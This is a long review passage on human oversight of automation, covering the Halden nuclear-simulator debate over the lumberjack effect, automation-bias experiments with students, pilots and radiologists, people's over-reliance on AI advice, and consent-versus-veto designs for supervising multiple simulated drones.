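Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned the task shortly beforehand. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the results therefore don't carry over to complex work. Four of the experiments used other participants. Two recruited military personnel, in one case for a task outside their expertise, one tested air traffic controllers, and one tested airline pilots. None of the four supported the prediction of harm. Three provided data on situation awareness, which did not fall as automation increased. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers tested return-to-manual performance, which did not change.

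Endsley later objected that some of these studies were very small. One had six participants, and another had three at each degree of automation. In both, she saw trends in the predicted direction, but they were not statistically significant.

Jamieson and Skraaning analysed a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). In 2002 the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, had put eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room. A computerised procedure system helped them work through their operating procedures. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from carrying out the procedure by hand to leaving much of it to the computer.

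Each run began with about half an hour of routine testing. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the pressure relief valves those pilot valves control had closed again. One relief valve stuck open. The computer could not continue because the conditions for its next step had not been met. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to seal the line. Then a disturbance elsewhere in the plant activated the relief system. If the crew had not closed the block valve, the plant could now lose coolant and its temperature could fall rapidly. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again and gave the crew another chance to deal with the stuck valve.

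The lumberjack effect did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect of automation on how fast the crews responded, how well they handled the fault or how heavy they found the work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The researchers measured it by asking operators after each run how important various process parameters had been, then comparing their answers with those of experts.

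The operators themselves were less positive about the automation. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning report that crews gave worse ratings for their cooperation with the computer, and for how well they stayed involved in the procedure, as the computer did more. Both differences were statistically significant, and the slides list them as support for the lumberjack effect.

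### What counts as an automation failure?

Wickens, Onnasch, Angelina Sebok and Manzey replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed while the computer kept working. The lumberjack effect occurs when the aid itself disappears or gives wrong advice. If the aid works and part of the plant breaks, more help from the aid might well make the fault easier to manage. Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures.

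They also distrusted the measure of situation awareness. The questionnaire tested whether operators knew, for example, that a valve's position was important, not whether they knew the valve was open. An operator with a good general knowledge of the plant might therefore answer well even if she had lost track of events. They also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings too easily.

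In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. To answer the complaint that they had too little data, they added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, but found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is their strongest reply, although the analysis could have missed a smaller effect. They suspected that the operators complained because they were unfamiliar with the new system or disliked automation. They also thought Wickens and his colleagues were unfair to be strict about their questionnaire, since the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted many indirect measures of situation awareness.

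Jamieson and Skraaning, however, changed how they classified the experiment. In their 2018 table, they listed its lack of a performance effect under routine work and left the return-to-manual column empty. A year later, they presented the experiment as a test of performance under failure. A stuck valve can reasonably go in either column, since dealing with broken equipment is part of an operator's normal job, but the computer also couldn't finish the procedure.

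The dispute then turned to the definition of failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that some researchers define it too narrowly, as a fault in the aid, and others too broadly, as anything the automation does that a person doesn't expect. They proposed sorting failures by how they arise. In the chemical plant, a loss of power to the computer would be an elementary failure. If a broken sensor gave the computer a false temperature and the computer responded as its programmers intended, that would be a systemic failure. If the computer switched from approval to veto without making this clear to the operator, that would be an interaction breakdown, meaning a failure of the human and the machine to work together.

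Fifteen commentaries followed in a 2024 special issue. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, called for an even wider view that includes all the people and machines in a system. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that experimenters can't test a concept that includes every undesirable outcome. None of the commentators defended the usual laboratory practice of making an automated function stop or err at random moments, with no cause that participants could discover.

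Endsley, one of the commentators, accepted the stuck valve as a realistic example of an automation failure, which weakens the main objection of Wickens and his colleagues. But she largely agreed with their other points and added that a valve stuck open in every run, so the crews would hardly have been surprised after the first. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the solution was far from obvious, since some crews never found the block valve and others applied it late or failed to reapply it in later runs. The task therefore remained difficult, but the crews may still have expected the fault.

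The argument about definitions matters because the two kinds of failure make different demands on an overseer. A computer that stops at a stuck valve alerts the crew to a problem they then have to solve, while one that misreads the plant and carries on gives no such warning. The Halden experiment tested the first kind of failure thoroughly, with repeated faults and licensed operators. Its results count against a large lumberjack effect in that situation but offer little evidence about the second kind.

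### Can anyone rank a real plant?

Jamieson and Skraaning drew on three other studies from the same research programme. One, from a French simulator in 2002, also compared degrees of procedure automation. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, but automation had no effect on how they handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload. The study is weak evidence about expert crews because the participants worked alone and did not have to use the aid, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators.

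In 2009, operators at Halden supervised a highly automated plant as it went from a cold start to half power. The researchers expected crews to lose track of the process when they had to assist the automation, and found 17 probable episodes of this in the performance data, recordings and interviews. After experts examined these episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. However, the study had no low-automation condition for comparison.

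Jamieson and Skraaning also re-examined a 1998 experiment in which plant experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to reproduce the classification from records of how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators had taken over from them manually. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any classification. A nuclear plant has interlocks that block dangerous actions, controllers that hold temperatures steady, and programs that start groups of components in sequence, all working at once. An experimenter can rank three versions of one aid by degree of automation, but a whole plant may not have a single degree of automation.

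Some practitioners had reached a similar conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had based their policies on fixed levels of automation. The airlines dropped the levels after finding that pilots combined autopilot functions in ways that did not form a simple hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did. These complaints are more about ranking automation by level than about the psychology behind the ranking. People may still lose track of a process when a machine takes over their decisions, even if no single level describes the whole machine.

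### Railway signallers

Experts outside nuclear plants can face these problems too. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson) tested six signallers from a busy London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. Signallers set the routes that trains take through junctions and stations. In the manual condition, they set every route themselves. In the middle condition, they could set one path for all trains arriving at a certain point, and had to intervene only for trains that needed another. In the most automated condition, a system used the timetable to set routes and decide which train should go first.

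Each signaller worked for half an hour at each level, in an order that varied between signallers. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced the closure of a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to send trains round it. The automatic route-setter couldn't reliably make good decisions in such conditions, so signallers had to stop it from sending trains to the closed platform.

The simulator scored each run by how well the trains kept to the timetable. The average was about 75 percent for manual work, 82 percent for the middle level of automation and 85 percent for the highest. Both automated conditions scored significantly better than manual work, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Because the score covered the whole half hour, a good first half could have hidden a poor second half, so the experiment can't show whether automation made the disruption itself easier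 or harder to handle.

The signallers also rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale:

| Automation | Before the closure | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 |
| Middle level | 3.31 | 4.37 |
| Highest level | 1.77 | 3.69 |

The closure raised workload most steeply at the highest level of automation, but signallers still found the work easier there than at the lower levels. The rise fits the idea that a person who has been watching must suddenly catch up with the traffic. Balfe and colleagues also found that signallers spent an average of about six minutes of each 15-minute period leaning back and watching their screens at the highest level, compared with less than half a minute when they worked manually. Signallers differed widely in this, and leaning back is only a rough sign of inattention, since an expert may follow the trains well from that position.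 Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated test of it for signallers.

### What holds for trained crews

For experts, the evidence is strongest that automation improves routine performance. The signallers kept better time with help, and the airline pilots in the 2014 meta-analysis also performed better as automation increased. Automation reduces workload less reliably. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had people act as reactor operators in three-person crews and follow simulated emergency procedures under approval or veto. Veto sometimes led to faster responses, but it increased time pressure and workload for some tasks, especially the simpler ones. The limited time to object may make operators feel hurried.

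The harm that the lumberjack effect predicts is harder to find among experts, but few experiments have looked for it where it is most likely, when automation fails without warning. A researcher told the signallers about the closed platform, and the nuclear crews could see that their procedure had stopped. Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment, the one in the meta-analysis that tested air traffic controllers, came closer to a hidden failure. Twenty controllers looked for conflicts between aircraft, with or without an automated aid. They did better with a reliable aid than without one, but tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than by hand. The second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so it is only weak evidence that expertise may give less protection against failures of this kind.

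Accidents involving trained professional pilots are another reason not to dismiss the lumberjack effect. Endsley reviewed 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents compiled by Gawron, and judged that 58 percent involved a loss of situation awareness or pilots who were out of the loop. But a collection of accidents leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident or the crew caught a failure in time, so it can't show that a higher degree of automation makes an accident more likely.

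The students in most of the laboratory experiments worked alone, whereas the nuclear operators worked in crews of three, where one member could catch what another missed. The operators also knew the plant well and faced a fault that stopped the computer. Any of these differences could explain why the licensed crews coped as well with more automation as with less. To separate their effects, experimenters would have to give the same aid to single experts and to whole crews, at several degrees of automation, and have it mislead them only once.

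## Do people check a machine's advice or simply follow it?

Advisory mode guards against a machine's mistakes only if the person checks each proposal before accepting it. Manzey's group in Berlin tested whether students do this, using an aid that gave correct advice for about two hours and then wrong advice once.

### One wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) taught 56 engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system normally kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature within range by itself. When a part failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click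 an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. For the second, a computer displayed a diagnosis of each fault. For the third, it also listed the actions to take, which the students carried out themselves. For the fourth, it displayed both and carried out all the actions once the student confirmed. All three aids are advisory, and the last is a case of approval.

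The students were able to check the aid's diagnoses. Each fault produced its own pattern of symptoms, and students could click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to test most diagnoses, though for the hardest faults the student also had to make two adjustments and watch their effect. All the students had passed a test on the faults at the end of training. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

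Everyone worked by hand for the first 40 minutes. The aided groups then used their aids for three more 40-minute blocks. The computer diagnosed 18 faults correctly during those blocks, but its nineteenth diagnosis was wrong.

| Group | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Approval | 5 of 14 (36%) |

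The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 unaided students did so, but 18 of the 42 students with an aid got it wrong. The three aids differed by only one or two students, which could easily be chance, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference. Students who had to plan and carry out the repair themselves accepted the false diagnosis about as often as those who only had to confirm the repair, and those who accepted it then repaired the wrong fault by hand.

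Students with the approval aid identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups. All three groups received the same diagnoses, so the approval group must have accepted them sooner. On the hardest faults, that group also tended to skip the test adjustments. When the researchers removed the aids for a final block, the approval group controlled the system slightly worse than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved with practice.

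Students who must press a button to approve a repair have a reason to hurry, because the sooner they agree, the sooner the computer fixes the fault. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues instead gave some participants a veto, and they spent longer checking. These participants had nothing to gain by hurrying, since the computer always waited a fixed time before acting. But Manzey and colleagues think this difference in time pressure, together with strong practice effects, makes the result hard to interpret.

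### Looking without seeing

The computer's record of their mouse clicks shows that 11 of the 18 students opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and then accepted it. Only the other 7 made their errors without checking.

These 11 had apparently kept up the routine of checking without paying attention to what they found. Students who rejected the false diagnosis spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it took no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at. However, the click record can't rule out that these students noticed the contradiction and sided with the computer.

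The researchers ran a second experiment, with 88 students and only the approval aid, to separate these explanations. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, they stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the false diagnosis, but it had been much too low. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the computer, and he couldn't give a clear reason for accepting its diagnosis. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 remembered the readings correctly.

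Four students is a small sample, and their memories may have shifted to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. Even so, the two experiments together make it unlikely that most of these errors came from people knowingly choosing the computer's diagnosis over the evidence. Of the students whom the aid had already misled once, 5 percent accepted the later false diagnosis, compared with 20 percent of those for whom it was the first, which supports letting trainees experience failures.

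These results suggest that requiring operators to look at the evidence before they confirm is a weak safeguard. Suppose the designers of the chemical plant lock the approval button until the operator has opened the temperature and flow displays. The lock would stop an operator who skips a display, as 7 of the 18 students did, but it would not have stopped the other 11, because it can't make an operator think about what she opens. It would also make the plant's log more misleading, because an investigator would read that the operator had looked at the evidence as well as agreed to cut the feed.

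People also check less when checking takes more work. The Berlin students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but completed only 91.1 percent of the necessary steps for the hardest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar effect in a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. A designer who wants real checking therefore has to make the evidence easy to reach and give the operator a reason to think about it. Critiquing systems, which comment on a person's own plan instead of proposing one, are meant to provide that reason.

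### Showing the ice or naming the remedy

An aid can show an operator what is happening or recommend what to do. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in an experiment on aircraft icing. Ice on either the wings or the tailplane can make an aircraft stall, but the pilot has to respond differently in each case. A status display shows where the ice is and leaves the pilot to choose the response, while a command display recommends one.

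*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001) reports a study of 27 commercial pilots, divided into three groups with a status display, a command display or no aid. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (2002), by Bragg, Basar and colleagues, which Sarter also co-wrote, gives more details. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, 16 of them with ice. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real icing would, so the pilots could feel signs of icing as well as read about it. The aids were right 70 percent of the time.

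Pilots did better with either display than without one when its information was accurate, and worse when it was not. Unaided pilots stalled 30 percent of the time. Pilots with an aid stalled 18 percent of the time when its information was accurate and 89 percent when it was inaccurate. According to Manzey and colleagues, most of the harm came from pilots who followed the aid even though what they felt through the aircraft contradicted it. Inaccurate information did more harm on the command display, and also when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing.

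Ericka Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2007 with simulated command-and-control decisions, as Manzey and colleagues also report. Every type of aid improved decisions when it was accurate and worsened them when it was not, and the harm was greatest when the aid recommended one option as the best. Unlike a pilot who is given a command, a pilot told only that the ice is on the tail still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit.

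It isn't clear why the Berlin students did no better with a bare diagnosis than with a recommendation. They had more time than a pilot close to a stall, which may have mattered, but both experiments used small groups. The stronger conclusion is that a status display can reduce the harm from wrong advice without eliminating it, since the display can also be wrong, for example by showing ice on the wrong part of the aircraft.

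Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues thought a command might be better when a pilot must react at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of a wrong action. They preferred a status display when a wrong action would be disastrous or when there is time to think. By this rule, the reactor's operator should see a statement that the water flow has dropped if she has eight minutes, but an instruction to cut the feed if she has only a few seconds.

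### When the aid stays silent

People also treat an aid's silence as advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* with a simulated flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer that announced these events and told them which button to press.

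In *Automation*, her report to NASA on the experiment, Skitka writes that the computer failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. Even so, those with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

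The students thought the computer was less reliable than it was, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors well. The computer announced 94 percent of events, but the students guessed about 81 percent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. People can thus believe that a machine often fails and still not check it. Students who felt that the computer let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, although a correlation can't show that this feeling caused the errors. The steering task probably contributed too, since it needed constant attention and the computer didn't help with it.

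### Wrong advice from AI systems

The aids in these experiments displayed short messages about gauges and faults. Modern AI systems can answer questions on almost any subject, and recent experiments have found that people also follow wrong answers from these systems.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult an AI chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave a right or a wrong answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people who consulted it scored 25 percentage points above those without AI when it was right, and 15 points below them when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot made people more confident in either case. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*,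 people rejected 42 percent of the faulty answers when they had incentives for accuracy, compared with 20 percent when they did not. Shaw cautioned that such puzzles demonstrate the effect cleanly but don't cover everything people do with AI.

An overseer who is unsure can also decline to decide and ask someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could choose that answer, with advice from a model that was usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the main results:

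| | Answered "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44% | 27% |
| AI available | 3% | 9% |
| AI available, with payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% |

People with AI also gave fewer correct answers than people without it, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge with bad ones. The model was far less accurate than anything a company would knowingly use as an adviser, so these figures show how strongly advice can influence people, not how often it does harm in practice.

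Expertise gives some protection against following a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The review notes that the ratings did not come from a real AI system, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice.

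People don't follow all advice, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on an identification task. Participants answered first and then saw a recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in only 9.0 percent of cases, and cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Answering first may have made them more inclined to defend their answer, right or wrong.

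An overseer needs to reject wrong advice and keep correct advice, which is a signal detection problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four interfaces with an AI whose advice was wrong in a quarter of the trials. The richest interface made people more reluctant to overrule the AI than the plainest did, but hardly any better at telling when they should. With the plainest, people overrode 43.8 percent of the wrong advice and 32.2 percent of the correct advice. With the richest, they overrode 35.4 percent and 22.6 percent. If overriding wrong advice counts as a hit and overriding correct advice as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.3 with the plainest interface and 0.4 with the richest, both close to guessing. The criterion (c), which is higher when people are more reluctant to override, rises from about 0.3 to 0.6.

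Hiding the AI's answer can prevent over-reliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI's suggestions adopted them 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Participants who answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answer did not show this over-reliance, but they scored about the same as people who had no help.

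### When good advice makes up for bad

A defender of advice can reply that people should follow a good adviser, and that a few bad decisions are a fair price for many better ones. Skitka's experiment supports this reply. Subtracting one of her averages from another gives the score on the 12 events where the computer was silent or wrong:

| Events handled correctly, on average | With the computer | Without it |
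|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the computer was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The computer's advice thus led users to get about 11 events right that they would otherwise have missed, and about 6 wrong that they would otherwise have got right, so it helped overall. But the computer was right on 88 events, and its users scored almost exactly that, so their supervision added very little. If they had handled the other 12 events as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95.

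Whether advice pays at all depends on how often it is wrong. The rule for the chemical plant, (1 − p)B > pC, applies here too, with B as the gain from right advice, C as the loss from wrong advice and p as the chance that the advice is wrong. Rearranged, it gives the highest error rate at which advice still pays:

p < B / (B + C)

In the icing experiment, accurate information reduced stalls from 30.00 to 18.08 percent, a drop of 11.92 points (B). Inaccurate information raised them to 88.89 percent, an increase of 58.89 points (C). The aid therefore reduces stalls only if it is wrong less than about 17 percent of the time. It was wrong 30 percent of the time in the experiment, and at that rate pilots would stall in about 39 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent without the aid. If it were wrong only 5 percent of the time, they would stall in about 22 percent.

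This calculation assumes that pilots respond to a better aid as they did to a poor one, but they might trust it more and check it less. Even if wrong advice always led to a stall, C would be 70 points and the limit would fall only to about 15 percent. So a very reliable aid that pilots followed blindly would still prevent more stalls than it caused, provided that its correct advice helped as much as before.

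How often advice can be wrong before it lowers the average score also depends on how well people do alone. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, correct advice raised scores by 25 points and wrong advice lowered them by 15, so advice could be wrong up to about 62 percent of the time and still raise the average. People often fail such puzzles without help, which left fewer right answers for bad advice to change. Advice is therefore most likely to do harm on tasks that people already do well.

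An average stall rate counts every stall as equally bad and mixes easy cases with hard ones. An icing aid might be wrong on 5 percent of all flights but on 30 percent of those with a rare kind of ice. An airline that installed it would have fewer stalls overall, but its pilots would be in more danger in the rare ice, where they have the least experience to help them recognize a wrong command.

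## Is it better to ask for consent or to allow a veto when one person supervises many machines?

A designer who worries that people accept bad advice can change only what the aid does when the operator doesn't respond. Under approval, the machine drops the proposal if it gets no answer, while under veto it goes ahead. Comparing these two arrangements is the most direct way to compare advisory and takeover modes, because the machine can make the same proposal on the same evidence in both.

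The choice matters most when one person supervises many machines, since she will sometimes be busy with one when another needs an answer. Most of the experiments use simulated drones, because armed forces want to run more aircraft with fewer people. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) notes that the Predator and the Shadow, two American military drones, each needed a crew of two.

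### What silence is worth

Suppose the operator leaves a share q of the proposals unanswered, and each of these is wrong with probability p. As before, B is the gain from carrying out a right proposal and C is the loss from carrying out a wrong one. Under approval, the unanswered proposals bring neither. Switching to veto therefore changes the average result per proposal by

q × [(1 − p)B − pC]

The part in brackets is the chemical plant's rule, applied only to unanswered proposals. If the operator answers everything, q is zero and the two arrangements should give the same result. A heavier workload or a shorter time limit raises q, and then the better arrangement depends on the machine's reliability and the harm from its mistakes. If one proposal in five is wrong, for example, veto does better only if a right action gains more than a quarter of what a wrong one loses. The formula assumes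 that people check the proposals they answer equally well in both arrangements, which they may not.

### Experiments with simulated drones

In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had people search for targets with up to four simulated drones, under manual control, consent or veto. They also varied the decision aid's accuracy. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) report in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that it also produced the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust.

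Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a 2004 follow-up found no difference, but the 2007 review, which they also co-wrote, counts it as another success for consent. The case for consent therefore rests mainly on the first experiment. The review also describes a 2006 project by Dunlap and colleagues, in which operators approved or rejected attack plans for four, six or eight unmanned combat aircraft. The plans were usually right, and the operators came to accept them automatically. They destroyed more non-targets as the level of automation rose.

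Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment with 12 people, most of them students or military personnel. Each supervised four drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The first showed the schedule as a table and the second as a timeline. The third also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators armed and fired the weapons themselves in these three versions, while in the fourth the computer did so after giving them up to 30 seconds to object.

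In the busier session, people using the third version, which made recommendations, scored worst. The veto group did about as well as the groups with the plain table and timeline. It also seemed to understand current events best, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the same experiment, found that the veto group's drones spent the least time waiting for attention.

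This is a poor test of consent, however, because the third version only recommended changes to the schedule, while the veto version fired weapons. The recommendations were also flawed because the display highlighted possible problems 10 or 15 minutes away as strongly as imminent ones. Operators under pressure kept asking for schedule changes to prevent the distant ones, which added to their work.

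This experiment's evidence against veto is just as weak. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the operator had to make sure no drone attacked it. Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. The veto group destroyed more than either timeline group, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to automation bias. But the differences between groups were not significant. People can also miss a message when they fire by hand, and the table group, who fired every weapon that way, also destroyed more cancelled targets than the timeline groups.

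Cummings and Mitchell still advise against veto where a wrong action would have severe consequences, but think it may suit reconnaissance. Operators of the Patriot missile system, for example, had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues. During the Iraq war the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were also confusing and the crews lacked training, so we can't tell how much the veto arrangement contributed.

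A cleaner comparison, Reynolds's *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (2009), found no difference between consent and veto. In it, 24 students checked images from a simulated drone under both modes. Software put a red box around the vehicles it classified as threats, and it was right 80 percent of the time. Under consent, the software waited for the student to accept or correct its choice on each image. Under veto, it accepted its own choice after 15 seconds unless the student had already responded, though the student could press a button to restart the countdown.

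The students answered correctly about 95.5 percent of the time under consent and 95.6 percent under veto. Given the spread of their scores, a true difference of more than about two percentage points is unlikely. Their ratings of workload and situation awareness were nearly the same. But they answered in under four seconds on average, and nobody let the countdown run out more than once. So q in the formula was almost zero, and the experiment hardly tested what happens when people stay silent.

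The students had good reasons to answer, since most images were easy to judge at a glance and Reynolds offered $100 to the best performer. In an earlier version of the experiment by Wasson, with a $20 prize, participants responded more slowly under veto (6.0 seconds) than under consent (4.6 seconds), but were almost equally accurate. Many of Reynolds's participants found the countdown more of a nuisance than a help.

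### Why the results disagree

Workload explains part of the disagreement. People who have time to answer every proposal gain little from a veto, but people who fall behind can benefit if the computer carries on without them. Reynolds cites a study in which airline pilots generally preferred consent but switched to veto when they imagined heavy workload, complicated tasks or time pressure. Their preferences fit the formula, but preferring a mode isn't evidence of performing better with it.

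The time limit can also change how carefully people check. In the 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, veto users, who had no reason to hurry, checked more than people who carried out the computer's recommendations by hand, and their fault-finding slowed less when the aid broke down. The veto users may have used the time the computer saved them to study each fault. An experimenter could separate this benefit from the effect of time pressure by locking the approval button for as long as the veto countdown lasts.

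If the operator doesn't respond, the machine goes ahead under veto but not under consent. As the machine becomes more accurate, a missed response is therefore less risky under veto but wastes more good proposals under consent. People also have less reason to check a more accurate machine, and if they approve its proposals without checking, consent offers little protection. None of these experiments varied workload, time limit and reliability together while keeping the proposals identical, so they can't show when one arrangement becomes better than the other.

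### How many machines can one person supervise?

How many machines one person can supervise depends on what the person has to do for each. Porat and colleagues found that experienced drone operators could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control only about three, if controlling included managing the mission and the camera. The display also matters, according to their first study, which had only five participants. With a paper checklist, an operator took five minutes to check the health of one aircraft. When the software marked abnormal readings and showed all the aircraft at once, the check took two minutes, and this did not change when the number of aircraft rose from five to ten.

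An operator can delay machines by failing to notice that they need her, as well as by answering slowly. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan separated the time drones spent waiting while the operator dealt with another drone from the time they spent waiting because she hadn't realised they needed her. Waiting in the queue made up 5 percent of the total in the quieter session and 11 percent in the busier one, while lack of awareness made up 63 and 72 percent. For a designer who uses consent, making an unanswered request hard to miss may therefore matter more than making it quick to answer.

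Some overloaded operators concentrated on one or two drones for a while and let the others wait, while other operators tried to keep up with all four. Cummings and Mitchell think the first strategy worked better. They describe one operator who tried the second, left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing it, and missed six targets. Under veto, the neglected drones would have continued to fire, which would have been good or bad depending on whether their orders were still valid.

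### Long, quiet shifts

Half-hour experiments with frequent emergencies leave out most of the real job. Predator operators work shifts of up to 12 hours, and MIT News reports that they spend most of that time watching and waiting.

A two-hour simulation with 131 students tested approval over a longer period. Each student oversaw four drones and had something to do about twice a minute. In one task they counted symbols on a picture, and in another they told enemy tanks from friendly ones. The computer recommended an answer, which the student had to confirm or change within 20 or 30 seconds. The computer was right 87 percent of the time for about half the students and 60 percent for the rest.

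The students' engagement dropped sharply even though they had to answer, and after about 45 minutes they began to leave more pictures unopened. On the harder task, judging tanks, the group with the less reliable computer became less accurate over the following hour, then recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could see the end was near. The other group's accuracy dipped less.

On the tank task, these students agreed with the computer less often as time went on, even when it was usually right. With approval fatigue, we would expect tired people to agree more often. The researchers suggest that tired students saw judging the computer's answer as one more task and ignored the answer to save effort. Fatigue can therefore lead people to ignore good advice as well as accept bad advice.

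Participants had even less to do in Hart's *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010). Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. Software planned the routes and prompted them to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants sat three to a room, with food, phones and internet access.

The required tasks took up only 1.9 percent of the operators' time, but the operators were busy for 11.4 percent because they made extra work by ordering searches and new plans. Video recordings showed that they gave the screen their full attention for 34 percent of the session and were completely distracted for 44 percent. For the remaining 22 percent, they watched the screen while eating, talking or doing something else. Full attention declined until the third hour and then levelled off.

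Performance did not fall in the same way. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier, busier experiment. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, the published version of the study, reports that reaction times generally got shorter over the four hours. But many events came with a prompt, so a distracted person could look up when one appeared. A fault without a prompt would have been a harder test.

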